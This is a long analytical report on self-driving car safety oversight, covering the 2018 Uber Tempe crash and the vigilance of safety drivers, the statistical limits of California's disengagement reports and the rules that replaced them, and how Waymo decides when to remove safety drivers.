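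The technical conflict was real, but Uber and Volvo solved it within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies set rules for which system's braking command took priority.

Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while a second sat alongside and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company put more cars on the road. The driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was using two people per car.

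A camera in each car filmed the lone driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding that many violations with so few checks suggests that phone use was more widespread.

Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look down, on the first lap, lasted 26.5 seconds and was on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

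### Cause, blame and aftermath

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

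The Board traced all of these to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also managed safety, with no experience in it. The division had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. The Board found no evidence that drugs or fatigue affected her. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, also contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight. The state did not ask companies to apply before testing with a safety driver.

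The criticism of Vasquez assumes that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Herzberg came into a driver's normal field of view when the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. The NTSB calculated that braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That figure is cautious, because at 0.92 g, the braking rate that police calculated for that road, a car can stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, which would have left a driver about 2.7 seconds to react.

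Tempe police also concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided Herzberg. Marc Green disputes this in *Death By Uber Part 2*. He considers their visibility test misguided and objects to their use of ordinary drivers' reaction times to judge someone supervising a self-driving car. In the test, an officer driving at 5 mph towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet, which is a poor guide to what a driver notices unprompted at 44 mph. Green's criticism does little to excuse Vasquez, who was looking away, but it is more damaging to Uber because it suggests that the company's emergency plan might have failed even with a conscientious driver.

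In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Authorities said she had been watching *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. They also blamed Uber for leaving her without a second employee, as Newsday reported.

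Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona operation. It returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB had urged federal regulators to require the safety self-assessments that developers submit voluntarily, and to evaluate them, but regulators have done neither.

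### Why a better system is harder to supervise

Vasquez's earlier uneventful laps may have made her job harder. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the findings, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem." The NTSB reviewed research from several industries that shows people detect fewer failures when an automated system fails less often.

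Improvements in the software may therefore add less safety than they seem to. Suppose a prototype needs a takeover every 100 miles, and an alert safety driver misses one in 100. A dangerous mistake then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If engineers improve the software until it needs a takeover only every 10,000 miles, but the driver now misses one in five, a mistake goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. The software needs takeovers one-hundredth as often, but the car and driver together are only five times safer. They would become more dangerous only if the driver's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the software's mistakes fell.

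In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for brief signals detect fewer of them as time passes, an effect now known as the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that observers may become worse at telling signals from other events, or more reluctant to report a signal. A safety driver could therefore notice a pedestrian but wait too long for confirmation that the car had not detected the person.

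Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock has argued that it comes largely from the artificial tasks experimenters impose. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports, however, that drivers' ability to detect critical events declines over time in realistic studies of automated driving.

Attention can decline quickly. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants followed a target in a driving-like task while responding to some signals and ignoring others, and their performance deteriorated within sessions of about 12 minutes. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) describes a Ford simulator experiment in which signs of fatigue were expected, based on earlier studies, after as little as 15 minutes of monotonous automated driving.

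Most recent experiments use Level 2 automation, in which the driver has much the same job as a safety driver. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people complete four simulated urban drives, two by day and two after dark, with and without automation. Each drive included six encounters with pedestrians or oncoming cars, three of which would end in a crash unless the driver acted. The researchers told participants that the automation could not respond to hazards. Most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when driving manually, but tended to wait until it had when the automation was on. They also detected hazards later in the dark than in daylight.

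In an earlier 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues summarise, drivers had to press a button when they saw a hazard. Their average performance was similar with and without automation, but it declined more steeply with automation, which a short test could easily miss.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the car does not recognise a hazard and gives no warning, as in Tempe. Each of the 48 participants faced six such failures in a driving simulator, including pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked car or crossed against a red light. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. Although everyone had practised handling one silent failure beforehand, the driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events the team analysed, about 15%. Drivers were much less likely to take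 over at night, and when they did, they acted 0.59 seconds later on average.

These participants were not professional safety drivers, who might do better. But they knew that failures were coming and faced six in one session, while a safety driver in a mature test car may go for days without needing to act. The experiment may therefore also underestimate the problem.

A car can remain in danger after its driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. In 2,031 of the takeovers that they examined closely, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these events, the time to collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it.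 When the driver braked, the lowest point came about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average. A safety driver therefore needs time for the braking to take effect as well as time to react. Because the data include only takeovers that happened, they cannot show how often drivers should have intervened but did not.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

In March 2015, three years before the crash, SAE published J3018, guidelines for testing Level 3 to 5 prototypes on public roads with a person supervising in the car. They cover the training and oversight of safety drivers, the choice of routes, gradual progress to more complex roads, and when and how the driver or the system should end autonomous driving. The 2015 edition sets no performance criteria or test procedures, so a company could not use it to show that its drivers were attentive enough.

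A driver who has been trained what to do may still stop watching. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that included jaywalking dummies, emergency decisions and the system's limits. After the crash, Uber introduced annual recertification and a new course of at least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation. More practice may well improve reactions, but the participants who missed silent failures in the simulator had also practised.

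Uber also told drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that offers some indirect support for this rule. Drivers in it reacted faster to failures that came without warning when they had their hands on the wheel than when they had them off. Such a rule still needs enforcement, but Uber's supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

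After the crash, Uber installed cameras that monitored the driver's gaze in real time. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. It would probably have caught Vasquez looking away long before the fatal lap. It is less useful against the lapses that vigilance researchers study, in which a driver looks at the road but fails to notice a hazard.

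A second crew member can also watch the road and discourage the driver from picking up a phone. Uber went back to two people per car in December 2018. In its 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked for either a second person or enhanced driver training on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, and by late 2019 every company testing there used two people. The NTSB endorsed the practice but did not measure its effect. The benefit must depend on what the second person does, since someone typing notes on a laptop may miss the same pedestrian the driver misses.

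Limits on working hours address tiredness. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half, but cut this to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's fatigue management programme for safety drivers. These limits are sensible, but in experiments attention can decline within 12 to 40 minutes. Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes when the crash happened, so neither Uber's old limits nor its new ones would have required her to stop.

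Another approach is to show the driver what the car has detected, so that the driver can notice if it has missed a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues tested this by projecting boxes around detected objects onto the driver's view. The boxes raised drivers' self-rated awareness by 0.61 points, from an overall average of 5.2, but no display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The team argues that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Showing the car's planned path instead of the boxes raised drivers' trust in the system, which is of questionable value when the system is about to fail.

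For a crash like Tempe's, the safety measure with the strongest evidence is the car's factory braking system, which does not rely on the safety driver. Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track test both indicate that it would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. Evidence on measures that rely on the driver is mostly indirect, although test fleets could provide better data because their recordings show both the hazard and the driver's gaze. Counts of takeovers, such as those in California's disengagement reports, cannot provide this data because they omit the times when a safety driver should have intervened but did not.

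## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026: what they counted

For more than a decade, every company that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report each year how far its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged. The DMV published the filings, and journalists and campaigners divided the miles by the disengagements to get a score for each company. The department said the reports were not designed for comparing companies. In April 2026 it replaced them with other measures.

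### The legal definition and its limits

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if it followed a detected fault in the driving system, or if the safety driver had to take over at once to keep the car safe. For a driverless test car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

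A detected failure is fairly easy to count, but what safety "requires" is a matter of judgement. Switching the system off to park at the depot was not a disengagement in the legal sense. When a safety driver braked because the car was approaching a cyclist a little fast, the company had to decide whether to count it.

The annual report was due on 1 January and covered the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also listed each car's autonomous miles by month. It did not have to explain how it had decided which takeovers were necessary for safety.

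The count also did not reflect how serious an event was. In Tempe, the system switched off when Vasquez turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. If the crash had happened in California, it would probably have added one disengagement to Uber's total, the same as a takeover for a misread lane marking.

The reports excluded simulation, private roads, other states and any system below SAE Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Even thousands of customers supervising a Level 2 system on Californian roads would have added no miles to the record. Uber's testing in Arizona was not counted either. Its Californian testing would have appeared late, because a company's first report could cover nearly two years. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the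 2017 figures that Uber did not expect to file until January 2019, ten months after the Tempe crash.

Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which became the most important omission as robotaxi services grew. When a company moves an established service from a testing permit to a deployment permit, its reports no longer include the driving it is most confident about. Its remaining test miles may come from new cities, new vehicles or unfinished software, so the company's success can lower its score. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required companies to report disengagements during both testing and deployment from July 2025, but deployed cars were still exempt in February 2026.

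The amount of testing also varied widely. Companies reported more than 9 million miles for 2023 and 4,498,066 for 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The total for 2025 was again above 9 million. About 553,000 of the 2024 miles were driverless. Twenty permit holders did no public-road testing in 2024, and nine companies that filed reports had stopped testing and left the programme. Any statewide average therefore described a different mix of companies each year.

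### The last annual figures

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled the figures for three companies from the DMV's data. The last column of the table adds a 95% interval for each rate, assuming that disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate per mile.

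| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

These three companies account for 4.7 million miles, about half of the DMV's total for 2025. The rest must come from other companies or from test miles that Consumer Watchdog did not include.

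The interval for Zoox is wide because 20 is a small count. Under the *Poisson distribution*, which describes the number of independent random events in a fixed amount of driving, a fleet that averages 20 disengagements a year will often have 15 or 25. The lower limit, 12.2, is the average at which 20 or more disengagements would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, 30.9, is the average at which 20 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing Zoox's mileage by these limits gives about 99,300 and 39,300 miles per disengagement.

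Even so, the intervals for the three companies do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. Zoox reported fewer disengagements per mile than Waymo, but that does not show that Zoox's cars were three times as safe, or safer at all.

A small difference in reporting could explain Zoox's lead over Waymo. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have reported 63 disengagements in the year instead of 20, and the difference of 43 is less than one a week across its fleet. If Zoox's staff classified one more takeover a week as unnecessary than Waymo's would have, that would account for the whole difference. The companies may also have tested on different roads, at different hours and with software at different stages of development. The figures excluded all of Waymo's commercial driving.

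Consumer Watchdog used the numbers mainly against Nuro, which was preparing the Lucid Gravity robotaxi with Uber. Nuro's rate had fallen from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, when the company reported 103 disengagements over 210,544 miles. The drop is too large to be chance and is a fair reason to ask the company what happened. But the figures are little help in judging the Gravity itself, because the reporting year ended on 30 November 2025, before the Gravity's main period of autonomous testing. Most of Nuro's 157,561 miles must therefore have come from other vehicles.

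The group also misread an average when it claimed that Nuro's cars "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements occur at random, once every 646 miles on average, a car has about a 34% chance of driving 700 miles without one (e^(−700/646)).

### How companies decided what to count

Companies could report very different totals for the same driving, depending on how they counted cautious takeovers. Safety drivers are supposed to step in when they have doubts, so many of their takeovers prevent nothing. Neither the driver nor the company can tell which ones at the time.

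Engineers use *counterfactual simulation* to try to determine afterwards whether a takeover was necessary. They take the car's recording of the seconds before the takeover, remove the safety driver's steering and braking, and let the driving software continue from that moment in a simulator. The takeover was necessary if the simulated car hits something or comes dangerously close, and precautionary if the car slows down and passes safely.

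Waymo simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and disregarded takeovers where the result would have been harmless, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. This is consistent with the old legal definition, because safe operation did not require the driver to take over if the car would have coped alone. The simulations also give engineers some of the evidence they lose when a safety driver intervenes.

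But the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. After the takeover, the simulated car follows a path that the real car never drove, so the recording no longer shows how other people would have responded. Engineers can let a cyclist continue along the recorded path, as though the real car were still there, or use a model of how cyclists react. If the model overestimates how well cyclists react, the simulated cyclist will brake or swerve in time, and a takeover that prevented a crash will appear unnecessary.

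Suppose a company's safety drivers take over 1,000 times in a million miles, and 50 of those takeovers prevent a collision. If the company reports every takeover, it records 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it uses a perfect simulator to identify the 50 that prevented a collision and reports only those, its figure for the same driving is 20,000. If the simulator wrongly classifies ten of the 50 as safe, the figure rises to 25,000, so a less accurate simulator improves the company's result.

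Khan and colleagues examined all the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that people had initiated most of the disengagements.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting | 23 | 18 |
| Disengagements | 8,216 | 6,562 |
| Initiated by the safety driver | 7,279 (89%) | 5,495 (84%) |
| Initiated by the system | 937 (11%) | 1,087 (17%) |
| Apple's share of the total | 73% | 49% |
| Distinct descriptions of the cause | 238 | 304 |

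The reports therefore measured the caution of safety drivers as well as the quality of the software. A company could have lowered its count without changing its cars by telling its drivers to be less cautious. In an analysis of the 2014 to 2019 reports, systems switched themselves off less often as companies accumulated miles, but takeovers by safety drivers increased slightly, according to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*. DEKRA, a vehicle-inspection company, offers two explanations. The drivers may have lost confidence in the technology, or they may have learned its limits and become better at supervising it, which would be an improvement even though it raised the company's count.

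Apple's share shows how much one company could affect the statewide total. Disengagements fell by 20% between 2022 and 2023 because Apple's fell by nearly half, while those of all the other companies combined rose by about half. In an earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise, two companies filed about 147,000 (92%) of the 159,840 disengagements reported between September 2014 and November 2018. The researchers left those out of their analysis of causes because the descriptions of driver takeovers were all the same.

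Stock phrases were common in later years too. In 2022 companies gave only one distinct description for every 35 disengagements. The DMV gave companies no list of causes to choose from, so some wrote a few words and others wrote sentences. Bosch, which did not report for 2022, supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions for 2023.

The causes stated in the reports are hard to interpret. Problems with planning the car's path fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while errors in predicting what other road users would do rose from 19% to 30%. Such a rapid shift is more likely to reflect changes in which companies reported and how they described disengagements than a change in the kinds of errors the cars made. Khan and colleagues mention both factors, along with software updates and changes in where the companies drove.

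### Were the cars improving?

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems if its roads and reporting habits stay roughly the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, tested for trends within companies in the reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They totalled 479 disengagements from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox by company and month.

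Their model treats each monthly count as a Poisson variable:

N ~ Poisson(x × exp(α + βt))

N is the number of disengagements a company reported in month t, and x is the number of autonomous miles it drove that month. The model includes mileage so that extra driving alone doesn't look like worse performance. α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the trend in that rate. Disengagements per mile change by a factor of e^β each month, so they are falling if β is negative.

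Adjusting for mileage changes the ranking considerably. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate per mile, while Pony AI had the fewest disengagements but nearly three times Waymo's rate.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Change per month | Dispersion (φ) | Adjusted standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | −2.1% | 2.03 | 0.016 |
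| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | −7.0% | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | −13.6% | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | +0.8% | 1.12 | 0.023 |

The dispersion column shows whether the Poisson assumption is realistic. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so φ should be close to 1. To calculate φ, the team squared the difference between each month's actual and predicted counts, divided it by the predicted count, added up the results, and divided the total by the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of months minus the two fitted parameters. Cruise and Zoox are close to 1. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance the model predicts and Pony AI's about three times, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

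Overdispersed counts contain less information than they appear to. If a difficult new route causes eight disengagements in one month, those eight are closer to one event than to eight independent ones. The usual correction, quasi-Poisson, multiplies the standard error by the square root of the dispersion parameter φ, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016.

Waymo's estimated slope of −0.021 is 1.9 standard errors below zero before the correction and 1.3 after it. The conventional threshold is 1.96, so the evidence for a trend was already borderline, and the correction leaves very little of it. Over a full year, the corrected 95% interval runs from a fall of about 47% in disengagements per mile to a rise of about 13%. Waymo's cars may well have improved during these two years, but the reports are not enough to establish that. Pan and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the programme should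 keep monitoring it instead of announcing progress.

The declines at Cruise (about 58% a year) and Pony AI (about 83% a year) remain after the correction. Zoox shows no trend, but it had driven only about 98,000 miles, too few to detect a moderate one.

The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain why the counts vary. Pan and colleagues suggest that bad months may cluster, or that the companies changed their routes or the makeup of their fleets. Their monthly totals also don't show differences between individual cars. Min and colleagues modelled those differences in an earlier study of the same programme and found improvement at some of the companies. Neither analysis can distinguish better driving from a company choosing to report fewer disengagements, since both would lower the count.

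The same correction would considerably widen the intervals for the 2025 figures. But even if Waymo's and Zoox's counts were as overdispersed as Pony AI's had been, the difference between them would still be too large to attribute to chance. That comparison is weak because of what the companies counted and where they drove.

### The arguments for and against the reports

Companies had long complained that the score rewarded the wrong behaviour. The simplest way to improve the score was to drive on easy roads. A developer that sent its cars into dense city traffic to learn faster would look worse than one that stayed in the suburbs.

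More worryingly, a company could also improve its score by asking its safety drivers to delay taking over and see whether the car would cope. People supervising automation already tend to react late, and even a short further delay can use up most of the safety margin. There is no public evidence that any company did this, but a safety measure should not give companies a reason to do it.

Cruise was among the critics. Khan and colleagues cite its blog essay *The Disengagement Myth* when they list reasons for a disengagement that have little to do with danger, including a driver's preference and courtesy to other road users.

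The record of the two best-known programmes supports the critics. Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 and Cruise 28,520. Neither figure was a good guide to what followed. Cruise lost its permits in 2023 after a crash involving one of its driverless cars. Waymo's average was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2020, which on its own would suggest that its technology had got worse, but by then it was running a large driverless service.

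The main argument for the reports was that the public had little else. MarkLines, an automotive data company, described the data in its *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* as limited but still the primary public source for assessing the companies. Filing was also compulsory, and The Robot Report noted that the DMV was suspending the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings, which had failed to submit a report for 2023. After the 2017 reports, Consumer Watchdog argued that disengagement and crash reports together gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The disengagement reports also supplied the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

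Miles per disengagement was most informative when it was low. In 2017, Mercedes's test cars disengaged almost every mile, and Bosch's every two or three. Cars that disengaged that often were not ready to drive without a safety driver, whatever their roads or reporting habits. Large changes over a long period were also somewhat informative. Zoox went from about 1,700 miles per disengagement in 2017–2019 to more than 60,000 in 2025. Stricter filtering or easier routes might explain part of this 36-fold increase, but probably not all of it. The measure was much less useful for comparing two mature programmes, which was what people most wanted to use it for.

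### What replaced them

The California DMV says it removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure, arguing that companies were spending effort on routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The department says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only technical failures and takeovers required for safety. If the regulator and the companies read the definition differently, that would help explain why the totals were hard to compare.

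The new measures appear in several reports, and a company's permit determines which reports it must file. The table follows the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that lead to a takeover | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, but only for Level 3 cars and driving systems supplied as a service |
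| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Autonomous miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within days, with monthly reports | Within days, with monthly reports | Within days, with monthly reports |

Companies must also pass on any police notice of a traffic violation within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. They now have to report mileage and immobilisations for their deployed fleets, which partly fills the largest gap in the old system.

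#### System failures

The closest successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the rules, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis, including cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company must report each time a safety driver takes over in response to such a failure.

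Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, companies can also no longer use simulations to decide which of these failures to report. They must report every one, giving the time, the location to within about ten metres, and a cause from set categories such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. The department can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event. These requirements should make descriptions more consistent than they were in the old reports.

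Companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction, and that may matter more than the simulations did. Software can misjudge a scene even when every part of it is working as designed. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, which attributed 69% to such shortcomings and 14% to faults in software, hardware or other systems. Most of the events that would once have counted could disappear from the record if companies read "malfunction" narrowly, but many will remain if they read "degraded" broadly.

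Uber's software had no broken part, but it was not designed to account for jaywalkers. Under a narrow reading of the new rules, a company could leave out takeovers caused by a gap like this, arguing that they were precautionary and that the system was working normally. A report of every takeover for a jaywalker would have been valuable evidence before the Tempe crash.

#### Hard braking

The final rule keeps the thresholds that the DMV announced in February 2026. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, a company must report an event if the driving system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (0.51 g) for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). According to the figures Peng used for the Mcity test, people brake this hard in fewer than one in 1,000 slowdowns but more than one in 10,000.

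Sensors can record hard braking without anyone judging whether it was necessary, which is a considerable advantage over disengagements. Hard braking is also common enough to produce useful numbers long before a fleet has many crashes. But a car may brake hard because another driver cuts in, it detected a pedestrian too late, or it detected something that was not there. Companies must therefore also report the kind of object that triggered the braking, including "no recognized object", along with its distance and closing speed. With these details, an analyst could separate many of the false alarms from the late reactions.

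The measure does not cover hazards the car fails to notice. The failure in Tempe would not have counted, because the software never braked hard. Braking by the safety driver does not count either. The speed-limit condition also excludes many city streets, where cars encounter most pedestrians and cyclists.

Counting hard braking may give companies a reason to limit how hard their cars brake. A company could lower its count by restricting emergency braking, as Uber did for other reasons, or by capping braking at just under 5 metres per second squared even when the car ought to brake harder. The count matters because the DMV considers it when a company applies for a driverless testing permit.

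#### Immobilisations and mileage

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene. The company reports how long the car was stopped, how its staff or others moved it, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency vehicles. It must also report if several of its cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. These incidents matter a great deal to firefighters and other drivers, and the old reports did not record them as a separate category. But immobilisation counts mostly measure excessive caution and technical breakdowns, not how often a car drives into danger.

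Mileage remains a weak point because the California DMV requires a total for each car under each type of permit, but not a breakdown by type of road or software version. Analysts will therefore know how many times a fleet braked hard on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, but not how many miles it drove on them. If they divide by the fleet's total miles instead, a company that tests mostly on slower streets will appear to brake hard on faster roads less often than it does.

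The change also leaves a nine-month gap in the record, because the last disengagement reports end in November 2025 and monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026. Most of the Lucid Gravity's supervised testing on public roads fell in that gap, so there will be no complete public count of how often its safety drivers had to take over.

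## Waymo: how the safety driver was removed, and what freeways revealed

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, uses many kinds of evidence to decide when its cars no longer need a safety driver. A low disengagement count is not enough to show this. Waymo has published an unusual amount about how it decides, and it repeats the process for each new city, vehicle and significant software release. In November 2025 it began offering the public driverless rides on freeways. Within a year its cars had driven into closed construction zones on at least four dates, and California had banned them from freeways.

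### From Castle to a public service

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It set up a mock town for closed-course testing at the former Castle air base in California's Central Valley. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company stages dangerous encounters on a closed track. The crew first rehearses with only one road user moving at a time. They mark the last point at which the test car can brake and a line that nobody else may cross. They use dummies instead of people where the risk is too high.

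The recordings from these track sessions are more useful than the runs themselves, because one afternoon's data can supply test cases for years. Engineers replay the sensor data in simulation with each new version of the software, often after changing the other road users' speeds or positions to make a collision more likely.

Waymo drove on public roads with safety drivers throughout this period. In 2015 it made what it calls the world's first driverless trip on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In 2017 it began regularly running cars in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat. When Waymo applied to do the same in California, it reported 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. The state granted the permit in 2018, according to Billington's *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless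 vehicles in California* (2018).

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 in parts of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. By then its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Most of the road evidence for opening the service therefore came from cars with a person ready to take over.

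Before removing the safety driver in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo compared those streets with the suburbs it already served. Its test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians on the city streets, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. The engineers kept the suburban test cases that still applied, dropped those involving roundabouts, and added new ones. In the new cases, a pedestrian broke out of a crowd, a worker jumped from the back of a double-parked truck, and a scooter rider swerved out of a crosswalk. Waymo also made the task easier by limiting the cars at first to roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less.

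Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that by February 2026 the company was serving six metropolitan areas and providing more than 400,000 rides a week. He put its total at nearly 200 million driverless miles (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*).

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's standard for safety is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase also found in industry standards and close to the wording of California's deployment rule. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind the company's safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo applies before it puts a new configuration on the road.

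| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car escapes conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive human |
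| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car will stop, crawl or get stranded where it should not |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
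| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new dangers in service, and whether the company acts on them |

Waymo predicts collision risk partly through counterfactual simulation. It adds the collisions its cars had to those its simulator predicts would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Data from these takeovers therefore helps the company decide when it can remove the safety driver. But the accuracy of the estimate, like that of a filtered disengagement count, depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

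Waymo sets a target for each of the twelve criteria before a review begins, and its managers then judge the results as a whole, without a formula for combining them. No single criterion automatically blocks a deployment, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Favarò and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. The paper omits the targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo considers but not how close a release came to failing.

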